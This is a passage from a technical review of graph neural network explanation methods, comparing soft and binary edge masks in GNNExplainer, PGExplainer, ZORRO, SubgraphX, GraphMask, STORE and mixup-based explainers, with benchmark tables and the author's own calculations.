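The correct explanation in the synthetic dataset BA-Community is a five-node house. To binarise GNNExplainer's mask, Funke and colleagues took edges from the top of its ranking until their endpoints included at least five nodes. This gave the soft-mask methods the right size without their having to find it, but the precision (the share of selected nodes that belong to the house) was still only 0.40 for GNNExplainer and 0.19 for PGExplainer. ZORRO reached 0.90 to 0.95, SubgraphX 0.72 and plain gradients 0.87. Gradients also scored 0.94 on a network after a single round of training, when its weights were still essentially random, so high precision here doesn't prove that an explainer has found what the network uses.

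ZORRO did less well on Amazon Computers, a much denser network of products that customers bought together, where a typical node has 708 others within reach. For the GAT, ZORRO's explanations had an RDT-fidelity of 0.98 but a validity of 0.47, while GNNExplainer's validity was 0.75. ZORRO's predictions stayed the same under nearly every random filling but changed more than half the time when the filling was zero. Both tests use the same binary mask, so making a mask binary doesn't guarantee that the explanation preserves the prediction.

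Searching over binary masks also doesn't settle which explanation to show. Funke and colleagues ran ZORRO repeatedly on each of 300 nodes, excluding what it had selected in earlier runs. About half of the nodes had between two and ten separate explanations that all passed the threshold of 0.85.

### SubgraphX: pruning nodes with a tree search

ZORRO builds its explanation up from nothing, while SubgraphX starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so its explanation is always connected.

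There are too many orders of removal to try them all, so Yuan and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the full graph, and each branch is the removal of one node. One iteration goes from the root down to a subgraph that is small enough, and the search runs 20 iterations. At each level it considers up to twelve removals, usually those of the nodes with the fewest edges, and takes the one with the highest value of

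Q + λ · R · √(visits to all options) ÷ (1 + visits to this option)

R is the score of the subgraph that the removal leaves. Q is the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier iterations reached through this removal. The fraction is large for rarely tried removals, so the search explores at first and later returns to the branches that led to good subgraphs. The constant λ, set to 5 or 10, controls how much the search explores. After the last iteration, the best-scoring final subgraph becomes the explanation.

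The score is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and each other node within the network's reach as a separate player. It draws a random set of the other players and runs the network twice, once with the candidate subgraph and once without it. In each run, it sets the features of all nodes not taking part to zero. The score is the average difference in the predicted probability over 100 draws.

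Yuan and colleagues prefer this to simply running the network on the candidate because it captures interactions with the rest of the graph. In the four-edge example, with the four neighbours as players and an output of 1 for a positive prediction, exact Shapley values differ from direct predictions as follows (own calculation):

| Candidate | Prediction from the candidate alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
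| One neighbour | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two neighbours | 1 | 0.67 |
| Three neighbours | 1 | 1 |

The value for one neighbour shows that the search is making progress, which the direct prediction doesn't. But two neighbours score less than three, even though two are enough for the prediction, because the remaining two could support it without them. SubgraphX's score therefore combines whether a subgraph is enough for the prediction with whether the network can make the prediction without it. A user who wants the smallest sufficient subgraph would need to run the direct test as well.

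If the edges stay in place, a node whose features are all zero still receives messages in the first layer and passes them on in the second. Information can thus leave the candidate subgraph and return through edges that the explanation doesn't include (own observation).

The 2021 experiments use five datasets: the 188 MUTAG molecules, BBBP (2,039 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier), Graph-SST2 (sentences converted into word graphs and labelled by sentiment), BA-2motifs and BA-Shapes. Yuan and colleagues turned the soft masks of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer into node sets by taking the end nodes of the most important edges, with the same maximum number of nodes for every method. They then measured Fidelity+ by setting the features of these nodes to zero.

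At similar sparsity, SubgraphX had the largest drop in five of six experiments and was slightly behind PGExplainer in the sixth, on BA-Shapes. On the sample of 50 BBBP molecules, SubgraphX scored 0.55, GNNExplainer 0.19 and PGExplainer 0.18. SubgraphX's score is about three times GNNExplainer's, or 190% higher, though Yuan and colleagues describe it as 300% higher.

These figures show that SubgraphX finds parts of the graph that the network needs, but not that the network makes the same prediction from those parts alone, which is what searching with a binary mask is supposed to ensure.

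### What a discrete search costs

A first pass from 25 nodes down to ten can involve 180 candidate subgraphs, each with 200 runs of the network, or 36,000 runs in all (own arithmetic). GNNExplainer needs at most 300. The two 2021 papers report these times per explanation:

| Method | Funke and colleagues, BA-Community | Yuan and colleagues, BBBP molecules |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.30 s | 16.2 s |
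| PGExplainer, after training | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| ZORRO, τ = 0.98 | 15.3 s | not tested |
| SubgraphX | 4,895 s | 77.8 s |

SubgraphX takes five times as long as GNNExplainer in one paper and 16,000 times as long in the other (own arithmetic). Part of the difference comes from the size of the graphs. The molecules have about 25 nodes, while a node in BA-Community has around a hundred others within reach, so the search tree has more levels and the GNN has to run on larger graphs. The GNNExplainer times also differ by a factor of 50 between the papers, so the two experiments must have used quite different settings or code.

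Yuan and colleagues consider 78 seconds acceptable for a better explanation. That is reasonable for a chemist studying one molecule, but not for someone who needs explanations for all 4,337 molecules in the larger mutagenicity dataset, which would take almost four days at that rate (own arithmetic). SubgraphX can search faster with some loss of quality. When it tried removing the nodes with the most edges first, its time fell from 107 to 22 seconds and its Fidelity+ from 0.66 to 0.61.

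### GraphMask: gates that can be exactly 0 or 1

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also want to remove edges completely, but they consider a discrete search too slow for their models, some of which have thousands of edges per example. They keep gradient descent and change the distribution of the weights.

PGExplainer's weights can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. GraphMask uses the hard concrete distribution, which stretches the same kind of weight slightly beyond both ends and then cuts off the excess. With a stretch of 0.1 at each end, chosen here for illustration, the gate z of an edge is

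s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + ω) ÷ τ)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · s − 0.1))

where τ is the temperature, as in PGExplainer. Every s below 1/12 now gives a gate of exactly 0, and every s above 11/12 gives exactly 1. At a temperature of 1 and a logit of 0, each of these happens in 8% of draws, and the other 83% are still fractional. At a logit of 3, 65% of draws are exactly 1 (own arithmetic). The gates therefore become more binary as the explainer becomes more certain, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that GraphMask ended up with scores close to 0 or 1 on average.

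Because a gate of exactly 0 now has a real probability, the explainer can count open gates instead of adding up weights. The expected number of nonzero gates changes smoothly with the logits, so gradient descent can reduce it. The objective is

expected number of nonzero gates + λ · (change in the output − β)

Here β is the largest change in the output that the user will tolerate. Training raises λ while the change exceeds β and lowers it otherwise. This adjustment replaces the fixed coefficient α in GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Halving all the weights lowers the older penalty as much as removing half of the edges does, whereas in the new penalty a weight of 0.01 adds as much as a weight of 1 (own comparison).

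Like PGExplainer, GraphMask trains one small network on many examples. But it chooses edges separately for each layer, so it may keep an edge in the first layer and drop it in the third. In one question-answering model, GraphMask kept a type of edge that made up 73.5% of the graph only in the first layer. Its explanations are more detailed than a single subgraph, but no single drawing of a subgraph can show what the GNN received.

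The most useful experiment for the dispute over binary masks is a toy task. A central node has edges of several colours, and the network must predict whether the node has more edges of one given colour than of another, such as more black than blue. In that example, the correct explanation consists of all the black and blue edges. The table gives each method's precision (the percentage of selected edges that are correct) and recall (the percentage of correct edges that are selected).

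| Method | Mask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient subgraph | binary | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| GNNExplainer | soft | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example separately | nearly binary | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GraphMask, one explainer for all examples | nearly binary | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The discrete search and GNNExplainer both fail by keeping a single black edge, because one black edge and no blue ones are enough for the network to predict "more black". Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. A search that starts from the network's prediction finds the fewest edges that reproduce it, rather than the edges the network used to make it. Sharing one explainer across examples helped, but making the masks binary didn't.

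The single edge is still a valid explanation under ZORRO's definition and Ying and colleagues' original one, since the network makes the same prediction from it. It counts as wrong in the toy task because the goal there is to identify the edges the network used.

### Straight-through estimators: binary forwards, soft backwards

A third approach uses only binary masks when it runs the network but treats them as soft when it computes gradients. Guerra and colleagues used this straight-through estimator to modify PGExplainer in 2022. For each edge with logit ω and sampled weight e, one training step is

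Forward: b = 1 if e is above the threshold, otherwise 0; run the network on b

Backward: treat b as equal to e, so that ∂b/∂e = 1

Update: ω ← ω − η · (∂Loss/∂b) · (∂e/∂ω)

where η is the learning rate. Without the second line, the threshold would block the gradient, just as a plain coin flip would in PGExplainer.

Guerra and colleagues dropped the entropy penalty because they found it no longer helped once the masks were binary. They also changed the random noise to −log(−log u), which in their experience gave weights slightly closer to 0 or 1. This noise is not symmetric, so with a threshold of 0.5, an edge with a logit of 0 stays in 63% of draws instead of 50% (own derivation), and sigmoid(ω) is no longer the probability of keeping the edge.

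The explainer was tested on ESAN, a network that splits each graph into many overlapping subgraphs and combines its results for all of them. Across eight versions of ESAN, edge AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.99 on BA-2motifs and from 0.58 to 0.90 on the larger molecule set. The original PGExplainer, applied to a GIN, scored 0.99 on BA-2motifs and 0.63 on the molecules. The explainer scored higher than the original on molecules for six of the eight ESAN versions, but the two were explaining different networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the binary masks from the effect of ESAN.

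One version had an average mask size of 0% on BA-2motifs but still had an edge AUC of 0.74, because edge AUC depends only on how the edges are ranked. ESAN also needs one mask for each of its subgraphs, and Guerra and colleagues add these masks and rescale the total to between 0 and 1, so the final explanation is a weighted graph rather than a binary one.

De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, use the same principle in XPlore, which looks for counterfactual explanations: the smallest changes to a graph that make the network predict a different class. XPlore stores a real number for every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge joins them. In each iteration it does the following:

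1. Turn the numbers into a binary graph with a threshold.
2. Run the network on this graph.
3. If the predicted class has changed and the graph is closer to the original than any found so far, store it.
4. Update the real numbers with the gradient of the loss.

De Sanctis and colleagues also recompute each node's number of edges from the binary graph, so a removed edge no longer affects a GCN's scaling. The third step matters most for the soft-to-binary gap. XPlore returns only graphs that it has already run through the network in binary form, so the result is correct even if the gradients were poor. GNNExplainer could do the same without other changes by binarising its mask every few steps and storing the best subgraph so far (own suggestion).

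XPlore improves validity, the share of graphs for which the method finds a change of class, by up to 56.3% over other counterfactual explainers on 18 benchmarks. Most of those explainers can only delete edges, while XPlore can also add edges and change node features, so the thresholding is at best one of several causes of the improvement.

The standard objection to straight-through estimators is that their gradients are biased, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose hard concrete gates partly for this reason. A small example (own derivation) shows the effect of this bias. Suppose the loss for one edge with weight w is (w − 0.4)². Removing the edge (w = 0) gives a loss of 0.16 and keeping it (w = 1) gives 0.36, so the edge should be removed. But the slope is negative at w = 0, which pushes the weight up, and positive at w = 1, which pushes it down. If the edge is sampled at random, these pushes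 cancel when it is present in 40% of draws, so training settles there instead of at zero.

The value of 0.4 is also the best soft weight, and this is not a coincidence. The network in this example runs only on binary graphs, but its gradient describes how it would respond to a weight slightly above 0 or slightly below 1. Straight-through training therefore still depends on the network's behaviour on weighted graphs. The problem disappears if the loss rises or falls steadily as the weight goes from 0 to 1, which He and colleagues found to be common in node classification and rare in graph classification.

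De Sanctis and colleagues claim formal guarantees of convergence for XPlore. Standard convergence proofs for gradient descent assume a loss without jumps, but the loss after thresholding is flat except for jumps where an edge appears or disappears. Such a proof would therefore apply to the relaxed problem and not to the binary one (own observation). The check in step 3 guarantees that a stored graph changes the prediction, but not that it is the smallest such graph.

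Hard concrete gates have the opposite weakness. Their gradients are unbiased, but only for an objective in which many gates are fractional. Maddison and colleagues describe this weakness for relaxations in general.

### When the binary subgraph is itself unfamiliar

The most serious objection to binary masks is that a subgraph without fractional weights can still be unlike anything in the network's training data. In BA-2motifs, for example, every training graph has 25 nodes, but a correct explanation has five. Schlichtkrull and colleagues themselves warn that a network trained on graphs in which every node has many edges may become unstable when some nodes have few, which is why GraphMask replaces messages instead of deleting them.

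*Beyond Soft Masks* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to meet this objection while keeping masks binary. Some earlier explainers use mixup, which combines the explanation with parts of other graphs so that the network receives a graph of normal size and shape. The paper argues that soft masks undermine mixup because they never remove irrelevant edges completely, and traces of those edges leak into the mixed graph. Its method, HPME, extracts a discrete subgraph by graph pooling, which shrinks a graph by merging or dropping nodes. It then exchanges whole structures between graphs instead of blending weights.

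The abstract claims state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real data but gives no figures. HPME's design is still a significant concession, since it treats a binary mask as necessary but not sufficient. It also brings back a difficulty that ZORRO has with noise. The prediction on a mixed graph depends partly on the borrowed structure, so a single mixed graph can't show whether that structure or the explanation produced the result (own observation).

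## The case for adapting the model to weighted graphs

HPME keeps the explanation binary and places it in a graph more like those the network was trained on. Another option is to keep the mask soft and retrain the network to handle weighted graphs. Chen, Ni and colleagues propose this in *From Binary to Continuous*, with a method called STORE. They posted the paper in August 2025 and have since revised and retitled it.

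The authors argue that a soft-masked graph is out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, because the networks in these benchmarks are trained only on unweighted graphs. The network's output on such a graph may be wrong, and so may the gradients that the explainer follows. The authors expect this to get worse as the explanation shrinks, because the size penalty pushes most weights towards zero, while every edge in the training data has a weight of 1. If they are right, the search is worst at finding the small explanations that users want.

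### Accuracy on weighted graphs

To test this, Chen, Ni and colleagues trained a GCN on unweighted BA-2motifs graphs, then measured its accuracy as they varied two weights, one for all motif edges and one for all background edges. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, the GCN classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when the motif edges had a weight of 0.9 and the background edges 0.3. That mask has a perfect edge AUC, but GNNExplainer's prediction loss would penalize it (own observation).

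That graph differs from the original in having fractional weights and weaker background edges, and the same heat map suggests that both differences matter. Accuracy is also low when motif edges weigh 1 and background edges weigh 0, even though neither weight is fractional, so a binary mask would not have avoided the problem. When all edges have the same weight, accuracy must still fall as that weight drops, since it is high only when the weight is near 1.

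A uniform change in edge weights can alter a GCN's output because the GCN usually adds an edge of weight 1 from each node to itself. Suppose every node has three neighbours and the GCN computes its scaling from the weights. On the unweighted graph, a node's own features and those of each neighbour all count for 0.25. If every original edge has weight 0.3 instead, the node's own features count for 0.53 and each neighbour's for 0.16 (own arithmetic). The network then combines its inputs in proportions that did not occur in training.

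How this misleads an explainer depends on which errors the network makes. Suppose it predicts "cycle" for any graph with low weights, which would give 50% accuracy on such graphs if the classes are balanced (own example). For a cycle graph, the prediction stays the same even when every weight approaches zero, so the size penalty can delete the cycle along with everything else. For a house graph, the search has to keep most of the background to preserve the prediction.

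Low accuracy doesn't prove that the gradients are bad, though. A network can misclassify a weighted graph even when raising the motif's weights would still increase the right class's probability more than raising the background's weights would. The count of gradient sign changes by He and colleagues is more direct evidence, and it suggests that the concern is best justified for graph classification, the task in all of STORE's benchmarks.

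The heat map for MUTAG also shows that the network's accuracy can remain high when the explanation edges have small weights and the other edges have large ones. Chen, Ni and colleagues suspect that the network uses spurious background structures. If so, an explainer that highlighted those structures would describe the network correctly but get a poor edge AUC as a result.

### Retraining in rounds

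STORE works with any explainer that produces a ranking of edges. With the shrinking schedule that the paper tests, it runs as follows:

1. Train the explainer on the current network.
2. In each training graph, mark the top k edges as explanatory. In the first round k is 90% of the edges.
3. Make a copy of the graph in which explanatory edges get random weights from a higher distribution and all other edges from a lower one.
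4. Retrain the network on the original graphs and the weighted copies.
5. Train the explainer on the retrained network and return to step 2 with a smaller k, which reaches 10% in the fifth round.

The early rounds use large subgraphs because their masks stay closer to the unweighted graph, where the authors consider the search reliable. Each retraining is then meant to make the search reliable for the next, smaller subgraph.

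The two distributions in step 3 are truncated Gaussians, that is, bell curves cut off at 0 and 1. They have the same standard deviation σ, and their means are Δμ apart. The user chooses Δμ and the probability α that an explanatory edge gets a lower weight than a background edge. These two numbers fix the spread:

σ = Δμ ÷ (√2 · |Φ⁻¹(α)|)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. STORE draws the lower mean at random between 2σ and 1 − Δμ − 2σ, which keeps nearly all weights inside the permitted range. With Δμ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, σ is 0.11 and the lower mean falls between 0.23 and 0.27. Most background weights then lie between 0 and 0.5 and most explanatory weights between 0.5 and 1 (own arithmetic). Edge AUC was highest with a Δμ of about 0.5 on BA-2motifs and 0.4 on MUTAG, though results changed little for Δμ between 0.1 and 0.7.

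With weights like these, the retrained network almost never receives an extracted subgraph, in which explanatory edges have weight 1 and the rest are removed. It learns to handle p(soft), so any benefit for p(sub) has to come from generalisation. It apparently does generalise to some extent, since accuracy after retraining was high over a wider range of weights, including the region where only explanation edges remain.

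### Edge AUC over ten networks

Earlier studies typically trained one GNN and explained only that network. Chen, Ni and colleagues found that some trained networks give much more stable explanations than others, so they trained ten from different random seeds and applied each explainer to all of them. The table gives the mean and spread of the edge AUCs for GCNs. In the last three datasets, a molecule's label depends on whether it contains a particular structure: a benzene ring, an alkane with a carbonyl group, or fluoride with a carbonyl group.

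| Dataset | GNNExplainer | With STORE | PGExplainer | With STORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.515 ± 0.107 | 0.528 ± 0.108 | 0.672 ± 0.326 | 0.758 ± 0.232 |
| MUTAG | 0.707 ± 0.086 | 0.720 ± 0.057 | 0.533 ± 0.272 | 0.774 ± 0.189 |
| Benzene | 0.604 ± 0.029 | 0.595 ± 0.026 | 0.541 ± 0.204 | 0.662 ± 0.152 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.650 ± 0.042 | 0.686 ± 0.026 | 0.778 ± 0.237 | 0.801 ± 0.227 |
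| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.640 ± 0.018 | 0.647 ± 0.019 | 0.784 ± 0.031 | 0.802 ± 0.020 |

PGExplainer improved on all five datasets, but the spreads are large. If they are standard deviations, the gain of 0.086 on BA-2motifs is smaller than its standard error of about 0.13, while the gain of 0.241 on MUTAG is more than twice its standard error of 0.10. These standard errors are this report's own calculations and treat the runs with and without STORE as independent. A seed-by-seed comparison could be more precise.

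Plain PGExplainer's ten AUCs on BA-2motifs vary so much that some must be below 0.5, because ten values between 0.5 and 1 with a mean of 0.672 can't have that wide a spread (own derivation). In the networks with AUCs below 0.5, PGExplainer mostly ranked motif edges below background edges. Part of STORE's average gain may come from fewer such reversals.

The consistent direction of the effect is more convincing than any single gain. STORE raised the mean AUC in 23 of 25 comparisons on GCNs and 23 of 25 on GINs (own count, including two mixing methods and a third explainer, ReFine). The 50 comparisons aren't independent, since they share datasets and probably networks, but chance alone would rarely produce so many gains.

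GNNExplainer's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. It runs the network on a soft-masked graph at every step, so a network that handles such graphs properly should help it a lot. But GNNExplainer's average gain was 0.012, compared with 0.098 for PGExplainer (own averages), possibly because PGExplainer also takes the network's node embeddings as input. Retraining changes those embeddings, so it could improve PGExplainer even if the gradients on weighted graphs were already fine (own observation).

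In an ablation that raises a related doubt, Chen, Ni and colleagues replaced the Gaussian weights with either random weights that ignore the explainer or uniform distributions that still favour the explanatory edges. The first row below repeats the plain PGExplainer results for comparison.

| Weights used in retraining | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.672 | 0.533 | 0.784 |
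| Random | 0.631 | 0.513 | 0.763 |
| Uniform, by importance | 0.678 | 0.757 | 0.795 |
| Gaussian, by importance | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.802 |

If the network's only problem were a lack of training on fractional weights, training on random ones should have helped. It made no clear difference, and all three means fell slightly. The paper attributes this to random noise disrupting learning. Random weights also rarely produce a strong motif on a weak background, so training on them may not have prepared the network for that pattern. But the ablation is equally consistent with STORE helping because it teaches the network which edges to rely on.

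AUC peaked in round 3 on MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl and declined slightly afterwards, and on BA-2motifs it levelled off after the same round. If k shrinks in equal steps, round 3 still marks half the edges as explanatory, about twice as many as a house motif contains (own arithmetic). Most of the benefit therefore comes before the subgraphs become small.

Chen, Ni and colleagues also report robust fidelity, a variant of the fidelity scores that deletes only a random fraction of the edges at a time. For PGExplainer, STORE changed the two scores as follows:

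| Dataset | Robust Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Robust Fidelity− (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.038 → 0.074 | 0.037 → 0.035 |
| MUTAG | 0.042 → 0.060 | 0.063 → 0.041 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.055 → 0.064 | 0.018 → 0.016 |

All six scores improve, but on BA-2motifs and Fluoride-Carbonyl the changes in Fidelity− are about a tenth and a quarter, respectively, of the spread between runs. The gain is clearer for Fidelity+, which measures whether the explanation is necessary for the network's prediction, than for Fidelity−, which measures whether it is sufficient. The text claims that STORE outperforms all baselines on both scores, but the table compares it only with PGExplainer.

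### Which network the explanation describes

After the first round, STORE's explainer explains a surrogate network instead of the user's original one. This is harmless if the user also deploys the surrogate, because the explanation then concerns the network in use. But someone who has to account for a decision the original network has already made needs a reason to believe that the two networks rely on the same edges.

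The training procedure gives little reason to expect the surrogate to match the original network. Step 4 uses the true labels as targets, not the original's predictions, so where the original is wrong, training pushes the surrogate to disagree with it. I suggest using the original's predictions as targets instead, which would tie the surrogate more closely to the network under study. This idea has a precedent in CGE, a 2023 method that treats the original network as a teacher and uses a student network to predict the labels of explanation subgraphs.

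Explaining the retrained network could hide flaws that a user would want to find in the original. Chen, Ni and colleagues say that on MUTAG the original network may rely on spurious background, while the retrained one focuses more on the explanation edges. PGExplainer's AUC also rose most on MUTAG, from 0.533 to 0.774. If both observations are right, the AUC improved at least partly because the network changed.

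A revised version of the paper defends the substitution with a proposition. It holds that the original and the retrained network share an explanation, provided that both have near-optimal accuracy and that the explanation is unique and stable. Each condition is demanding:

- **Accuracy.** A three-layer GCN in an earlier paper by some of the same authors had a test accuracy of 100% on BA-2motifs but only 80.4% on MUTAG. The condition is thus least plausible on the dataset with the largest gain.
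- **Uniqueness.** A molecule with two benzene rings has two explanations for the label "contains benzene". ZORRO found several separate explanations for about half of the nodes in its own test.
- **Stability.** The ten-seed experiment exists because networks trained in the same way gave explanations of very different quality.

Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show which edges a network relies on. BA-2motifs graphs have about 25.5 edges on average, which is consistent with 25 for a graph with a cycle and 26 for one with a house. A network could therefore classify every graph correctly either by recognising the house or by counting edges. If it counted edges, no edge would matter more than any other (own example).

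STORE's scores also do not measure the soft-to-binary gap, since neither edge AUC nor robust fidelity compares p(soft) with p(sub). The closest evidence is the heat map after retraining, which shows improved accuracy both on weighted graphs and on graphs reduced to their explanation edges. This suggests that the gap is smaller for the surrogate. A direct test would run both networks on every learned mask and on the subgraph extracted from it, for four runs per graph (own suggestion).

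STORE also requires the training data, the labels and permission to retrain. By my count, five rounds require training the network five more times and the explainer six times in total, so the method suits a developer better than an outside auditor.

### MixupExplainer: borrowing a background

Two earlier methods leave the network frozen and complete the explanation into a graph that it is more likely to recognise. The first is the work of Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*. To score a mask on graph a, they draw another graph b from the dataset at random and mask it with the same explainer. They then place the two side by side with these edge weights:

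Edges of a: λ · (mask weight)

Edges of b: 1 − λ · (mask weight)

A few random edges connect the two graphs. The frozen network runs on the combined graph, and the explainer adjusts the mask so that the prediction matches the label of graph a. With λ = 1 and perfect masks, the network would receive the motif of graph a and the background of graph b, which together resemble an ordinary graph from the dataset.

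The masks stay soft throughout. An edge of b with a mask weight of 0.4 enters the mixture with a weight of 0.6, so mixing adds fractional weights instead of removing them. Mixing restores the missing background but still gives the network the kind of input that STORE criticizes. STORE itself points this out, and HPME criticizes soft mixing for a related reason.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the mixed graphs follow the same distribution as the originals, but the proof assumes perfect masks and a background that is independent of the explanation. It also leaves out the connecting edges and the extra nodes. On BA-2motifs the mixture has 50 nodes, twice as many as any training graph (my calculation).

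Even so, the edge AUCs rose considerably. On BA-2motifs, mixing raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.660 to 0.869 and PGExplainer's from 0.679 to 0.920. The gains on MUTAG were smaller, from 0.539 to 0.612 for GNNExplainer and from 0.843 to 0.871 for PGExplainer. The network's internal representations of different graphs were also compared, to check that mixing makes the input more familiar. On BA-2motifs, the cosine similarity with the original graph's representation was 0.579 for the correct explanation alone and 0.901 for the mixture.

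The best setting on BA-2motifs was λ = 0.1, which is odd given the rationale. At that setting, the edges of a weigh at most 0.1, while those of b, including its motif, weigh at least 0.9. The network therefore receives b almost intact with very little of a, and b belongs to the other class about half the time. This may work because most of the input is close to an ordinary unweighted graph, where the gradients are more reliable (own interpretation). That would support STORE's diagnosis, but not the idea that a's explanation needs a neutral background.

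### ProxyExplainer: generating a background

A background from another graph may not fit. In a real molecule, the atoms around a functional group depend on the group, and mixing ignores this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, therefore train a generator to build the background from the same graph. Their method, ProxyExplainer, uses auto-encoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it:

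1. A PGExplainer-style network gives each edge a soft weight.
2. One auto-encoder reconstructs the weighted explanation.
3. A second, variational auto-encoder reconstructs the rest of the graph with random variations.
4. The sum of the two reconstructions is the proxy graph, on which the frozen network makes its prediction.

The generator learns to make proxy graphs resemble the originals, and the explainer learns to preserve the prediction. Training alternates between them.

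ProxyExplainer's masks are soft too, since they follow the same binary concrete distribution as PGExplainer's. As I read the formulas, the proxy graph adds more fractional values, because the decoders output numbers for pairs of nodes instead of a list of edges. The proxy graph may resemble the training graphs in its overall structure, but it is weighted.

Using the rest of the same graph creates a risk that MixupExplainer doesn't have. If the explanation misses the motif, the motif is in the remainder, and a good generator will reconstruct it there. The network then makes the right prediction from the proxy graph even though the explanation is wrong. Only the random variation in step 3 counters this, by making the remainder less reliable than the explanation (own derivation).

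Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how far several kinds of graph are from the originals, using the number of edges per node, clustering and the graph's spectrum. On MUTAG, the total distance was 1.03 for the correct explanations, 0.81 for PGExplainer's and 0.32 for the proxy graphs. The correct explanations were the least like the originals, which is a problem for any method that judges a subgraph by running the network on it alone.

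ProxyExplainer had the highest edge AUC on all six datasets in its own paper, including 0.977 on MUTAG and 0.935 on BA-2motifs. Both completion methods did worse in STORE's later experiments. The table compares the three papers.

| Explainer | Dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Chen, Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | BA-2motifs | 0.679 | 0.734 | 0.672 |
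| MixupExplainer | BA-2motifs | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.847 |
| ProxyExplainer | BA-2motifs | not tested | 0.935 | 0.729 |
| PGExplainer | MUTAG | 0.843 | 0.832 | 0.533 |
| MixupExplainer | MUTAG | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.799 |
| ProxyExplainer | MUTAG | not tested | 0.977 | 0.614 |

One likely reason is that the two papers tested different numbers of networks. In the 2024 paper, a gradient method without random steps has a spread of zero over ten runs, so all ten runs seem to explain the same GCN (own inference). The 2025 averages cover ten GCNs, and ProxyExplainer's spread on BA-2motifs grew from 0.008 to 0.226. A good result on one network may not hold on another. The MUTAG figures may also come from different data, since the 2025 paper reports 4,337 molecules in the text and 2,951 in a table.

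The 2025 results also allow the two remedies to be compared on equal terms, and neither was better on all five datasets. MixupExplainer without retraining had a higher AUC than PGExplainer with STORE on BA-2motifs (0.847 versus 0.758) and a slightly higher one on MUTAG. PGExplainer with STORE had the higher AUC on the other three datasets, with a lead of 0.36 on Alkane-Carbonyl. Adding STORE to MixupExplainer raised its AUC on four of the five datasets, though mostly by a small amount.

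### Earlier accounts of the shift

Chen, Ni and colleagues list identifying this shift as their first contribution, but the general problem was known well before. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues objected to fractional weights because of introduced evidence. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they were pointing out distribution shift in this kind of explanation "for the first time", though they credited an earlier attempt to reduce it by relaxing the size penalty at the start of the search. However, the shift they described is mainly between whole graphs and small subgraphs, and they didn't treat the fractional weights in their own mixtures as a problem.

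Retraining also has precedents. Luo, Zhao and colleagues trained a GNN further on sampled weighted graphs in the 2024 version of PGExplainer, and the older MetaGNN trained the network and the explainer in turn. In evaluation, *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model to handle the altered inputs used for scoring. STORE adds a retraining schedule aimed at the weights an explainer produces and a map of accuracy against edge weights, which made a general suspicion about soft masks measurable.

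Networks with built-in explanations can have the reverse mismatch. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), most of them sample discrete subgraphs during training but switch to soft masks at inference, because soft masks give more stable results. Even a network trained jointly with its explainer may still need to adapt to weighted graphs, since its training did not include the smooth, noiseless masks used at inference.

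## How much fidelity is lost when masks are made binary

Retraining a network or redesigning the search is worthwhile only if binarising the mask loses substantial fidelity. Measuring that loss directly requires running the same frozen network on both the soft-masked graph and the subgraph cut from that mask, which few papers do. The original GNNExplainer and PGExplainer experiments, like most of the STORE comparisons, score only the ranking of edges. Most fidelity benchmarks run the network on extracted subgraphs, while work on networks with built-in explanations usually runs the network on soft-masked graphs.

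Few studies score the same masks in both soft and binary form. Funke and colleagues' ZORRO comparison does so for node and feature masks, and *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) does so for edge masks. There may be other such studies, but neither of these reports the difference between the soft and binary scores.

### The same edge masks, soft and binary

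Wang and colleagues trained GCNs on BA-Shapes and on two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. They ran PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer with nearly all its default settings and scored each mask twice, once as a weighted graph and once after dropping every edge with a weight below 0.5. Their score, general unfaithfulness, compares how the network responds to noise on the full graph G and on the explanation E:

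Unfaithfulness = average of [(F(E) − F(E with noise)) − (F(G) − F(G with noise))]²

F is the network's output for the predicted class, and lower values are better. One kind of noise randomly shifts each edge weight by up to 0.5 in either direction, and the other deletes edges with a probability of 0.5.

| Dataset | Noise | Soft mask | Cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | shifted weights | 0.28 | 0.26 |
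| BA-Shapes | deleted edges | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Cora | shifted weights | 0.09 | 3.81 |
| Cora | deleted edges | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Citeseer | shifted weights | 0.17 | 3.25 |

Making the masks binary has almost no effect on unfaithfulness on BA-Shapes. On Cora it raises unfaithfulness by a factor of 42 for shifted weights and 5 for deleted edges, and on Citeseer by a factor of 19 for shifted weights (ratios calculated for this report). Wang and colleagues conclude that the low-weight edges are not just noise, and that the problem can go unnoticed on synthetic data. This seems plausible, since a BA-Shapes label depends on a small motif, whereas many citations can each provide a little information about a document's topic.

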